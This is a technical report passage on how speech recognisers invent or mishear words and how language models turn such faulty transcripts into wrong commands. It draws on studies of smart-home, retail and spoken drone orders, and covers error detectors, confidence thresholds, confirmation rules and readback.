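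The rates are high because the researchers chose difficult segments, and they state that the collection does not reflect how often hallucinations occur in normal use. If the recognisers invented nothing in the unchecked segments, the rate over all 57,390 would have a rough lower limit of about 1.5% for large-v3, and between 1.3% and 2.8% for the seven models. These figures are close to the result Koenecke and colleagues report in *Careless Whisper*, although they looked for longer additions, while HALAS includes single invented words.

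Most of the inventions were short. On average, a model's ten most frequent inventions made up 55% of its total, and all seven models invented "you", "okay" and "thank you". "Yes" and "ahead" were also common, and on a radio net either could be mistaken for a reply or permission to proceed. A language model used to grade the damage to the meaning classed as severe more than a quarter of the inventions from large-v3, CrisperWhisper and Parakeet, and more than 38% of those from large-v2 and the two Canary models.

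### Can software find the inventions?

In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used the HALAS annotations to test detectors of invented text on the output of Whisper large-v3. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of inventions it found with the share of its alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 100%.

| Method | Needs the correct transcript? | F1 |
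|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence values | No | 23.6% |
| Language model reading the transcript | No | 32.8% |
| Measures such as speaking rate and repetition | No | 37.7% |
| Language model comparing the transcript with the correct one | Yes | 58.7% |
| Whisper's internal decoder values | No | 62.1% |
| Measures that also use the correct transcript | Yes | 62.8% |
| Decoder values and all text measures combined | Yes | 68.3% |

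A system that receives live orders has no correct transcript to compare against, so the decoder values are the best option. Jasiński and colleagues claim that a detector based on these values beats the best text-based one, citing an F1 of 65.5%. That figure matches their cross-validation result on the training data. On the separate test data, the decoder values scored slightly lower than the text measures.

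The detector found two-thirds of the inventions in the test data, and 58% of its alarms were correct. Judging by the published scores, it also flagged roughly 9% of the transcripts without inventions. If 14 of 1,000 ordinary messages contained invented text, a detector with the same error rates would catch about nine of them and raise about 85 false alarms. The number of false alarms would probably be lower in practice, since the HALAS segments are unusually hard.

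The detector did best on recordings longer than eight seconds, and many orders are shorter than that. The invented text that every detector missed was almost all single words such as "was" or "the", and an invented "not" in an order would be just as short.

### Why audits report 1% and laboratories 40%

Both audits examined almost only audio that contained speech. Koenecke and colleagues cut their recordings around each utterance, and the HALAS annotators discarded segments in which nobody spoke. The audits show that recognisers invent text even when nobody is trying to make them do so, and roughly how often this happens in interviews and business calls. Because they left out most silence, they do not show how often it happens on a radio net that is silent most of the time.

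*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites the 1% from *Careless Whisper* next to the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues measured on non-speech sounds. The two figures are compatible if the overall rate depends on the mixture:

$$r = (1 - e)\,s + e\,n$$

Here $r$ is the share of all segments with invented text, $e$ is the share of segments without speech, $s$ is the rate of invented text on segments with speech and $n$ is the rate on those without. Suppose a recogniser monitors a radio net where 80% of segments have no speech, a hypothetical figure. With $s$ at 1% and $n$ at 40.3%, invented text would appear in about 2 segments with speech and 322 without, out of every 1,000 segments. The overall rate would be 32.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for other mixtures, and with $n$ at the 89.9% that Zolkepli measured on clips whose labels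 ruled out voices.

| Share of segments without speech | Overall rate if $n$ = 40.3% | Overall rate if $n$ = 89.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 20.7% | 45.5% |
| 80% | 32.4% | 72.1% |

Even one empty segment in 100 raises the overall rate by 40% to 90%, so trimming the recordings more or less strictly can change an audit's result considerably.

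The example is simplified. The 1% rate comes from the 2023 service, and the other two rates come from large-v3. The audit covered longer additions, while the laboratory tests counted any word. Interviews are much clearer than radio speech, so the rate on spoken orders would probably be higher than 1%.

The share of empty segments depends partly on system design. A recogniser that runs only while somebody holds down the transmit button receives few of them. On an open channel, a voice activity detector can remove most of them. If invented text got past it on about 5% of noise clips, as in the laboratory, the 322 faulty segments in the example would fall to about 42, still about 20 times the number of orders with invented text.

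## What a language model does with a faulty transcript

A misheard or invented sentence does no harm until another program acts on it, and in a cascade that program is a language model. The model may repair the mistake, fail in a way that somebody notices, or turn it into a command the commander never gave. Several studies from 2026 measure how often these outcomes occur, but nearly all of them use requests to phones, homes and office software rather than orders to vehicles.

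### 594 spoken requests

The most direct measurement comes from SpeechEvalX, a test that Wang and colleagues built for *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*. It contains 594 spoken English requests from two public collections. The right response was a single structured command for 540 of them and no command for the other 54. Three recognisers transcribed the requests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, produced commands from each transcript and from the correct text. A command counted as correct only if it used the right tool with the right values.

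| Transcript | Word error rate (WER) | Correct actions | Share of 594 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 0% | 489 | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 445 | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 435 | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 427 | 71.9% |

With Whisper's transcripts, the model failed on 149 requests, a quarter of the total. Even with perfect transcripts it failed on 105 (17.7%), so recognition errors added a net 44 failures, or 7.4 percentage points. The figure is net because a faulty transcript occasionally led to the right command where the correct one had not.

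A larger language model would probably reduce the 105. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave written requests to one family of models in *From Text to Voice*, and accuracy rose from 26.6% for a version with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.7% for one with 32 billion. The model in SpeechEvalX has 7 billion parameters.

The failures that recognition adds may be harder to remove this way, because a more capable model has nothing to recover a key word from once the recogniser has lost it. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* compared how well four language models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, answered spoken questions from a written passage. The larger models did better overall, but noise lowered all four scores by a similar proportion. At the worst noise level, where Whisper got half the characters wrong, the models kept between 63% and 71% of what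 they had scored with perfect questions.

SpeechEvalX used synthetic speech, and the error rates of 6 to 8% are far below the roughly 50% that Whisper reached on Chicago police radio. The loss on a radio net would almost certainly be larger, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

The test also left out requests that need several commands at once, such as an order to send three drones to three places. These seem to suffer more from recognition errors. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) used spoken versions of the same family of tasks as *BFCL Audio*, one of Wang and colleagues' two sources. Switching to a more accurate recogniser raised the average score only from 73.0% to 74.6%, but raised the score on requests for several actions from 55.1% to 61.1%.

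### Which words do the damage

Wang and colleagues then changed single words on purpose. To compare seven kinds of edit on the same requests, they chose 210 requests in which they could make one edit of each kind. The table gives the net fall in correct actions, in percentage points, for the main model and a second, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column shows how often an action failed after each kind of error that the recognisers themselves made on the full set.

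| Kind of word changed | Loss, Qwen | Loss, Llama | Failures after real recognition errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 | 23.3 | 20 of 42 (48%) |
| Number | 21.9 | 19.0 | 35 of 104 (34%) |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 | 15.7 | 37 of 128 (29%) |
| Word that selects the action | 12.4 | 10.5 | 23 of 87 (26%) |
| Other detail of the command | 9.5 | 8.6 | 29 of 159 (18%) |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 | 3.3 | 19 of 201 (9%) |
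| Any other word | 1.4 | 1.0 | 17 of 236 (7%) |

The ranking is the same in all three columns, but the last column is weaker evidence because a transcript with several errors can count under several headings.

Negations are the most dangerous words to get wrong, but the recognisers seldom got them wrong. Errors in numbers and names were followed by 72 failures in total, compared with 20 for negations. An armed force that wanted to prevent the most failures would therefore start with numbers and names, which are common in military orders, while one that worried most about the worst single failure would start with negations.

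Even an altered negation turned a right action into a wrong one in only 58 of the 210 requests, probably because other words still made the meaning clear. The requests were probably long, since each had to contain a place for all seven kinds of edit. A short order such as "Do not engage" has no other words to make its meaning clear if the negation is altered.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the kind of word affected by an error predicts a failure better than simpler measures do. A statistical model given only whether the error touched an important word separated failures from successes with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the kind of word raised the score to 0.78. The method requires the correct transcript, so it can help a team compare recognisers before buying one but cannot warn an operator during a mission.

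### Harmless, visible and valid but wrong

Three things can happen to an order after a transcription error. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a smart-home study, has examples of the two bad ones.

The error may be harmless, as when "a" replaces "the" and the command stays the same.

The system may fail visibly. In the smart-home study, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model produced a command to deactivate the feet. Because no device is called "feet", ordinary software can reject the command and ask the speaker to try again.

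The system may also produce a valid command that is wrong. When somebody said "Turn off the screen brightness" over a babble of voices, Whisper transcribed it as "turn off this room privately", and the language model issued a correctly formed command, for a function that exists, to switch off privacy mode. A person who wanted a darker screen would have had privacy mode switched off without being told.

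In SpeechEvalX, the single-word edits turned a right action into a wrong one 216 times. Only six of the outputs were malformed. Another 48 had missing or invalid parts, which software could often catch. In 17 cases the model acted when it should not have, or did nothing when it should have acted. The remaining 145 (67%) named the wrong tool or gave a wrong value. Checking against a list of permitted values would catch some of these, as it would catch "feet", but it would miss the name of a wrong drone that is also on the list.

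A valid but wrong command is the worst of the three outcomes because later stages of the system have no grounds to reject it. After a visible failure, the commander can repeat the order in a few seconds, but only a readback or the sight of the wrong aircraft moving would reveal a silent one. Better language models may make this outcome a larger share of all failures. They produce fewer malformed commands, so the commander gets fewer warnings that an order was misheard.

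Speech seems to cause much the same mix of failures when no transcript is involved. Laskar and colleagues looked at requests that a model handled correctly as text but got wrong as audio. More than half of these failures were commands with the right structure but a wrong value (57.2% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5). Another 26 to 37%, depending on the model, were errors in deciding whether to use a tool. Every request in that test needed a command, so in these cases the model presumably failed to act, which an operator would notice sooner than a wrong value.

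The usual accuracy score also counts lucky results as successes. In SpeechEvalX, 25 edited transcripts led to the right command even though the correct transcript had not. In *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule. In their example, a customer asks for a parcel to go to "fifteen Oak Street" and the number drops out of the recording. An assistant that guesses fifteen and places the order breaks the rule, even though the parcel arrives. An assistant that sends the parcel to number fifty and later corrects the mistake also breaks it. They have not yet run the test on real systems. The rule suits weapons well, because a drone that fills in a missing grid reference from the previous order will be right often enough to look reliable.

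### When the right response is to do nothing

A good language model may use context to recover an order that was misheard, but it cannot recover one that was never given. If Whisper transcribes a minute of engine noise as "Move to the bridge", any command the model issues is wrong, and a model that is good at inferring what a speaker probably meant will only find the most plausible wrong command. The system is safe only if the model can decline to act.

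Models that take speech directly are not very good at deciding when to issue a command. Laskar and colleagues converted 300 written requests into speech with six synthetic voices. Some called for a command, and for the rest the model should have answered in words or asked for more information.

| Model | Correct when a command was needed | Correct when none was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.7% | 43.9% |
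| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 74.1% | 58.8% |

Qwen3-Omni scored 92.7% on genuine orders, the best of the three, but it was the worst at recognizing when no command was needed, issuing one for more than half of those requests. A buyer who tested it only on genuine orders would miss this weakness.

The small model in SpeechEvalX did better. It got 48 of the 54 no-command requests right from perfect text and 46 from Whisper's transcripts, but 54 requests are too few to conclude much. Neither test included sentences that a recogniser had invented from noise, so neither directly measured how a language model handles them.

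The closest thing to a faulty transcript is speech that the machine should ignore. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) used smart-glasses recordings of people near the microphone talking to each other. Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, responded to 41.2% of these remarks by carrying out a command. The researchers tried several ways to stop this.

| Method | Remarks acted on | Genuine requests served |
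|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 41.2% | 88.4% |
| Act only if transcript confidence is high, otherwise ask | 36.5% | 79.0% |
| Best written instruction to the model | 19.4% | 84.7% |
| Separate decision program | 7.9% | 84.6% |

Transcript confidence helped little, because a remark meant for somebody else can be transcribed perfectly. The decision program instead combined several estimates, including whether the speech was addressed to the machine and how serious a mistake would be, and chose to act, wait, ask a question or stay silent. It asked a question on a third of the recordings. The 84.6% result holds only if every question to a genuine user got a useful answer, and it falls to 79.0% if one in five did not.

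When Latif and colleagues estimated from the transcript alone whether a remark was meant for the machine, their decision program acted on 21.6% of the remarks instead of 7.9%. People use much the same words with each other as with a device, so the evidence of whom they are addressing is in the sound. An order such as "Move to the bridge" also looks the same in a transcript whether a commander said it or the recognizer invented it from engine noise. But Latif and colleagues have not tested their program on invented sentences, and its measure of transcript confidence comes from Whisper's own probabilities, which are often high for stock phrases.

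A model with access to the sound may still not use it. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026), the speech language model Step-Audio chose the right tool for 96 to 97% of ordinary commands. The paper also tested the same commands from a different speaker in a different setting, which the model should have ignored. On a radio net, such a speaker might be an intruder. Step-Audio stayed silent 1% of the time. Another model, Kimi-Audio, stayed silent 14% of the time, but it chose the right tool for only about half of the ordinary commands.

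### How sure is sure enough?

Latif and colleagues derive a rule for when a system should act and when it should ask. Suppose a correct action is worth $G$, a wrong one costs $C$, and a question costs the user an effort $\kappa$ but always settles the matter. If $p$ is the probability that the action is what an authorised person wanted, then acting is worth $pG - (1-p)C$ on average and asking is worth $G - \kappa$. Acting is the better choice only when

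$$p \ge 1 - \frac{\kappa}{G + C}$$

With $G$ at 1 and $\kappa$ at 0.3, an action with a cost of 1 requires 85% certainty, and an action with a cost of 10 requires 97%. The system must be that certain that the words were meant for the machine, that the speaker had the authority to give the order, and that the transcript is right. A system that is 95% sure of each, independently, is only 86% sure of all three. It could read out the weather but should ask before doing anything with a cost of 10. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a similar principle in its scoring, under which an assistant should clear up doubtful names and codes before an irreversible step, but not before a simple lookup.

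A question sent over a jammed radio may go unanswered. An extended version of the rule allows for this. With a penalty of 0.5 for ignoring a genuine request, the 97% threshold drops to 95% if four questions in five get an answer and to 86% if only one in five does. Applied literally, the rule lets a machine act on weaker evidence as the link gets worse, because asking is less useful. The remedy is to set a realistic penalty for mistakes. If the penalty for a wrong action is 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold stays above 99.8% even on the worse link.

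### Does a warning help?

A simple remedy is to tell the language model that its input may contain errors. The Korean study tested this with 1,500 questions in a synthetic voice, mixed with noise at seven levels and transcribed by Whisper. In one version of the prompt, an extra sentence explained that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain mistakes, and told the model to infer what the speaker had meant.

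The warning sentence barely changed the F1 scores of the two larger models (+0.006 and −0.002). It lowered the scores of two smaller models, by 0.008 for one with 7 billion parameters and by 0.037 for SOLAR-10.7B. The transcripts were identical in both conditions, so this is fairly good evidence that this particular warning does not help.

The likely reason is that the warning did not show which word was wrong. In one of the study's examples, translated into English, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became one about the calendar of "the first dynasty", and nothing in the new sentence looks like a mistake. The warning also encouraged the model to guess, which is a bad habit for a machine that carries out orders.

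Telling a model to hold back may work better than telling it to guess well. In the smart-glasses experiment, the best prompt told the model to stay silent unless its user was addressing it and to reason about who was speaking to whom. This cut the share of remarks the model acted on by about half. However, the experiment used a different model and a different task, and even the best prompt did more than twice as badly as the separate decision program.

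### Passing on the recogniser's doubts

A recogniser normally considers several candidate texts and passes on only the most likely, but developers can have it pass on more. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) gave Gemini 3.8 Flash, a recent Google model, ten worked examples and the five best candidates for each stretch of speech, and asked it to write the correct transcript. The recordings were made with distant microphones in meetings (original WER 30%) and at dinner parties (64%).

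The language model removed 6% of the word errors in the meetings and 5% at the dinner parties. Always picking the best of the five candidates would have removed 28% and 27%, so most of the errors could not be fixed by choosing between whole candidates. A list of candidates may be more useful for detecting possible errors than for correcting them. If three candidates contain "drone two" and two contain "drone three", the system has good reason to ask for confirmation, whichever is right. Parashar and colleagues did not test that use.

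Some software can use all the candidate transcripts. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), a study of spoken questions to a search system, describes running Whisper five times with different amounts of randomness and pooling the documents retrieved for each version of the question. A few extra documents do little harm in a search, but a drone cannot carry out five versions of an order.

Parashar and colleagues' own method uses a small program that runs after the recogniser and estimates, word by word, whether a clearer recording would change the transcript. The program then asks the speaker to repeat the doubtful stretch, quoting the words on either side. With up to six interruptions per minute of audio, this removed 23% of the word errors in meetings when a synthetic voice gave the replies, and 16% when the replies came from recordings made close to the speaker's mouth. At the setting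 where 70% of its alarms were right, the program found only about a third of the wrong words.

Missing words are a harder problem, because a confidence score belongs to a word and a deleted word has none. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes separate detectors trained on the internal values of an Nvidia recogniser, including one for speech the recogniser skipped. That detector found 92% of the deletions when pieces were cut out of the recordings, 40% under simulated packet loss, which is closer to a failing digital radio, and 24% in echoing rooms. It raised false alarms on less than 1% of the audio on average. It would probably miss a word removed by push-to-talk clipping, since the recording contains no trace of that word.

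The other detectors distinguish words that noise has damaged from words the recogniser does not know. The language model can then ask the speaker to repeat the damaged words and spell the unknown ones. The complete system reduced the WER by up to 31% and improved task results by up to 19%. Another language model, which knew the right answer, played the user, and a synthetic voice spoke its replies clearly.

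Real users have more trouble. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined conversations with telephone and retail assistants, where recognition errors fell mainly on names, numbers and addresses. Some callers carefully spelled out their names, but the system still could not recover. Others gave their phone number in the requested format, were asked for it again, and ended up with a human agent. A user's answer to a question passes through the same recogniser as the original request and, on a radio, through the same noise. An operator under fire also has no human agent to fall back on.

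### Letting the model have the sound

A speech language model does not use a transcript. Choi and colleagues compared two such models with cascades built from Whisper and language models of the same size, after training both on the same written examples. In one test, the models had to turn each of 591 spoken smart-home commands into one of 42 functions with the right values. The next table shows the results with and without background babble as loud as the speaker, alongside those of Laskar and colleagues, who used clear synthetic speech.

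| Study and model | Sound | Speech language model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Clean | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| | Babble | 55.3% | 44.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Clean | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| | Babble | 49.2% | 44.7% |
| Laskar and colleagues, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | Clean | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Laskar and colleagues, GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Clean | 59.2% | 58.8% |
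| Laskar and colleagues, Qwen3-Omni | Clean | 60.4% | 58.9% |

On clear speech, the choice makes little difference. In loud babble, the speech models did better by up to 10.5 points, which agrees with the Korean study's result for spoken questions. The two studies share two researchers and both rely on the Qwen2.5-Omni family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Billa found the opposite in babble with a Google model on another task. Even in the babble where they did better, the speech models got about half of the commands wrong.

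The kind of error also differs. In the noisy "Heat down" recording, the speech model produced the right command to lower the heat. In another, a user asked for rap music and Whisper transcribed the request correctly, but the speech model produced a command for rock, keeping the sense of the request but changing the exact value. Across a larger collection of household requests in babble, the 7-billion-parameter speech model led its cascade by 7 points at identifying what the user wanted done, but by less than 2 points on the names and values involved. The 3-billion-parameter version had no lead on names and values. For music, getting the general idea right is mostly enough. In "Drone two, hold at the ridge", the system must get "two" and "ridge" right as well as the general idea, "hold".

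A system could run both kinds and ask the operator whenever they disagree. Latif and colleagues list agreement between recognisers among the signals a decision program should use. Agreement would be a less reliable signal than disagreement, since both kinds can make the same mistake, as Billa's matched systems often did.

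## Spoken drone commands tested from voice to instruction

A 2026 study by Ameri and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden appears to be the closest public test to military tasking. It measured how often spoken orders to a group of drones became the right commands, although no drone flew and no real operator spoke.

### Ten thousand synthetic orders

A program generated the orders at random from grammar rules. Speech software then read them aloud, imitating 14 recorded voices with 11 regional accents of English. Whisper transcribed the audio both clean and with added background noise. Rnj-1, a small language model running on a local computer, turned each transcript into a command. The model could choose among 13 actions, including INSPECT, LAND and ABORT, and address one of five drones, one of three coloured teams, or all the drones.

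The researchers gave the model two sets of instructions. The plain set contained only examples of orders and their commands. The other added the rules for repairing sound-alike words, such as changing "drone too" to "drone two". The table shows the results of 10,000 runs.

| Audio | Repair rules | Right action | Right addressee | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | No | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
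| Noisy | Yes | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |
| Clean | No | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
| Clean | Yes | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |

The repair rules raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in both conditions, but the system still got three in ten orders wrong in clean audio and nearly four in ten in noise.

The part of a command naming the drone or team caused more trouble than the part giving the action. Whisper often wrote "four" as "for", "red" as "read" and "blue" as "blew", and without the repair rules the model failed to match many of these to a drone or team. Numbers and names also caused the most failures in the tests on everyday requests.

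The scores do not cover the location or other details of an order. A command that sent the right drone to the bridge instead of the ridge would count as correct, so the share of completely correct orders was probably lower than 70.5%.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of command words. Whisper did far worse on "zoom" than on any other action, writing it as "soon", "zone" or "some", and once turning the end of "Drone four, zoom" into "person". It almost always got "altitude" right, even in noise. Longer, more distinctive command words are a simple way to reduce errors, and the spelling alphabet used on radio relies on the same principle.

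Repair helped with every accent. In noise, the largest gain was 15.8 points, for the Jamaican voice. But the study had only one or two voices per accent, so it cannot separate the effect of accent from that of the individual speaker.

### What the failure rates measure

Ameri and colleagues also measured three kinds of outcome that accuracy does not distinguish. The catastrophic failure rate is how often the system executes a critical command by mistake, such as landing a drone that was not ordered to land. The spurious execution rate covers less serious mistakes, such as asking the wrong drone for a status report. The intervention request rate is how often the system stops to ask the operator, which matters because a system that asked about every order could have no catastrophic failures and still be useless.

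With the repair rules, the catastrophic failure rate fell from 0.414 to 0.153 in noise and from 0.320 to 0.074 in clean audio. The paper does not specify what these rates are proportions of, so 0.153 cannot be read as 15 catastrophic failures per 100 commands. In noise without repair, the catastrophic and spurious rates add up to 0.636, although only 57.5% of the commands had a wrong action or addressee. At least one of the rates must therefore be calculated over a subset of the commands, perhaps only the critical ones.

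The rates also seem inconsistent with the system's own rules, which require an operator to confirm every critical command. Under those rules, the system would never execute a false ABORT without approval. The experiment had no operators, so the rates presumably count the false critical commands that the software produced before that check.

The researchers introduced some of the failures deliberately. They removed the addressee from 15% of the orders, as an overloaded operator might, and changed harmless orders into critical ones, such as "Report" into "Abort", with a probability of 5%. If they made that change before the speech software read the order aloud, the recording contained the word "Abort", and no recogniser could have recovered the original.

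The synthetic voices make the results harder to apply to real operators. Some recordings were hard even for people to understand, which probably raised the error rate, though Ameri and colleagues argue that real speech is often unclear too. But the voices did not hesitate, correct themselves or strain to be heard over an engine, and the paper does not give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of its noisy condition. The difference between the two sets of instructions is therefore more reliable than any single accuracy figure.

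### The case for and against repair

The argument for repairing faulty transcripts is that drone operators use a small vocabulary, which makes the intended words easier to guess. Whisper transcribed "show feed" as "Sophie", but on a drone channel the speaker is much more likely to have meant "show feed" than a woman's name. A system that rejected every transcript with a wrong word would discard many orders that a human colleague would understand, and a soldier under fire may have no time to repeat them.

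However, the same rules can produce an order from speech that was not meant as one. Whisper sometimes wrote "room" for "drone" and "to" for "two". If a soldier near an open microphone remarks, "There's room to land," a model that has learned to reverse those mistakes might produce the command "drone two, land". The experiment contained only genuine orders, so it could not show how often this happens. The same risk arises when a recogniser turns engine noise into a few stray words.

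Repairing a transcript also removes evidence of a fault. "Drone tool, hold" would fail visibly, because no drone has that name. Once the model changes it to "drone two", the command looks the same as one the recogniser transcribed correctly. If the operator had said "drone four", nobody downstream would see a reason to check.

The accuracy figures do not settle the argument because they give only the net effect of the orders the repair rules fixed and the correct ones they spoiled. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) counted corrections and new errors separately. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the transcripts from a separate recogniser and asked it to fix the mistakes, with or without access to the recording. The table shows how many transcripts went from entirely correct to containing an error.

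| Recordings | Text only | Text and audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 13.8% | 6.9% |

On the medical recordings, the model working from text alone introduced about as many errors as it fixed, so the overall word error rate (WER) barely changed and did not reveal the new errors. The replacements were plausible; Whisper had misspelled the antifungal drug oxiconazole, and the model changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid. When the model corrected its own earlier transcripts instead of another recogniser's, it changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

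These percentages include harmless spelling changes, and the instructions differed between the two conditions, so access to the audio may not explain the whole difference. A second model, Voxtral, rarely made edits and did not show the same pattern. The drone system's closed list prevents it from inventing a drug name, but every entry on the list is an action a drone can perform, so the drone could still carry out a wrong choice.

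*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) also found that language models invent text when a simple prompt asks them to correct transcripts. It proposes checking whether a transcript contains an error before correcting it, then verifying the correction. A drone system could use a simpler check, in which ordinary software compares the command with the transcript. If the command is addressed to drone two but the words "drone two" do not appear in the transcript, the software can mark the addressee as a guess and ask the operator. This check would not depend on the language model to flag its own repairs.

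### What the confirmation rules would catch

Ameri and colleagues set out a policy for deciding when to execute a command. The software applies these checks in order:

1. If the model finds no command in the transcript, the software tells the operator.
2. If the drone cannot perform the action in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground, the software rejects the command.
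3. If the confidence score is below a lower threshold, it asks the operator to repeat the order.
4. If the order needs an addressee, it looks for drones that fit. It reports a problem if there are none and asks the operator to choose if there are several.
5. If the action is critical, it asks for confirmation whatever the score.
6. Otherwise, it executes the command if the score reaches an upper threshold, and asks for confirmation if not.

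The following invented cases show how the checks would work.

| Order | Transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drone two, inspect the ridge | Drone too, inspect the ridge | Repaired, then executed or confirmed, depending on the threshold |
| Drone two, land | Drone three, land | Operator has to confirm, and can catch the error |
| Drone two, inspect the ridge | Drone three, inspect the ridge | Probably executed by the wrong drone |
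| Drone two, abort | Drone two, report | Status report, and the mission continues |
| Nothing (engine noise) | Drone two, go to the bridge | Probably executed |

Mandatory confirmation is the strongest of these checks because it does not depend on the score. But it applies only after the model classifies an action as critical, so it protects against a false "abort" but not a missed one. It also delays a real abort, which may be the most urgent order an operator gives. A designer could reduce the effect of this delay by having the drone hover immediately and then ask whether to abandon the mission, since hovering is usually easy to reverse.

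The effect of the thresholds depends entirely on the score, which in the experiment came from the same language model that interpreted the order. If the model gives a clean order 1.0 and a repaired one 0.9 after the penalty for repairs, an upper threshold of 0.95 would send every repaired order for confirmation, while a threshold of 0.85 would send none. Because recognisers often write "two" as "to" or "too", the stricter setting might require confirmation for a large share of the orders to drone two. The paper does not give the thresholds, so readers cannot tell how strict the tested system was.

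### How well models judge their own certainty

Research on other tasks gives little reason to trust such a score. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) gave eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters two multiple-choice tests and asked them to state their confidence. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

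A threshold works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Shen measured this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' results ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the questions on one test correctly, but its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance (0.51).

Recalibration does not solve this problem. A developer can learn from past results that a model's answers scored at 95% are right only 70% of the time, and relabel the scores. But if the relabelling keeps the scores in the same order, wrong answers that scored above right ones will stay above them. Shen then looked for thresholds above which, with statistical confidence, no more than 20% of answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and none had one for an error rate of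 10% or less. Thresholds also did not transfer from one test to the other, so a threshold that works in a laboratory may fail on a different mission.

Larger models can do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, compared with 0.1875 for the benchmark's baseline, calibrated random guessing. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model of the kind developers choose for speed, scored 0.367. A drone system that must work without a connection to a data centre will probably use a small model.

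None of these studies asked a model to interpret an order, which may be easier to judge than a quiz question. But in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. This overconfidence was worst when their internal probabilities showed real uncertainty, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

### Reading back the words or the command

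A readback lets the operator check an order without relying on the score. The system can read back either the transcript or the command that the language model made from it, and each reveals different mistakes. In the table, the operator said "Drone two, halt when you reach the ridge".

| Mistake | Transcript read back | Command read back |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser writes "three" for "two" | Wrong drone | Wrong drone |
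| Recogniser drops "when you reach the ridge" | Condition missing | Condition missing |
| Model drops the condition | Sounds correct | Condition missing |
| Model interprets "halt" as ABORT, not SUSPEND | Sounds correct | Wrong action |

The mistake in the last row is realistic. Ameri and colleagues found that their model confused "abort", which ends the mission, with "suspend", which makes the drone hover, when the speaker used phrases such as "halt" or "stop what you are doing". Reading back the transcript would falsely reassure the operator, because the words would be correct even though the drone was returning home.

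Reading back the command is therefore the better choice if there is time for only one. The operator has to compare "suspend" with the word they used, so the system should use plain language, such as "drone two will hover". If the operator has a screen, it can also show the transcript, which helps explain where a wrong command came from.

People often miss mistakes in both kinds of readback. Air traffic controllers missed 40% of pilots' wrong readbacks in one set of recordings. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) asked 48 people to read sentences aloud, played back each transcript in a synthetic voice, and asked whether it matched. The participants were right 76% to 85% of the time, depending on how the system played the transcript, but they found only 49% of the individual errors: 62% of the missing words, 49%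 of the replaced words and 2% of the added words.

The 2% is worrying because invented text consists of added words. The figure may exaggerate the problem, since participants had to mark an added word by clicking a small button between two others, and some may have noticed the word without marking its position. Still, most rated the task as easy while missing half the errors. They were probably sitting somewhere quiet, while an operator with an engine running and other drones to watch would probably do worse.

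Slowing the voice only when the recogniser's confidence was low gave the best result, 85%, compared with 80% at normal speed and 76% when the voice was always slow. Only the difference between 85% and 76% was statistically significant. The confidence signal came from the recogniser, not from a language model's assessment of its own answer. In a pilot test, the chosen confidence threshold flagged 85% of the transcripts with errors and 25% of those without.

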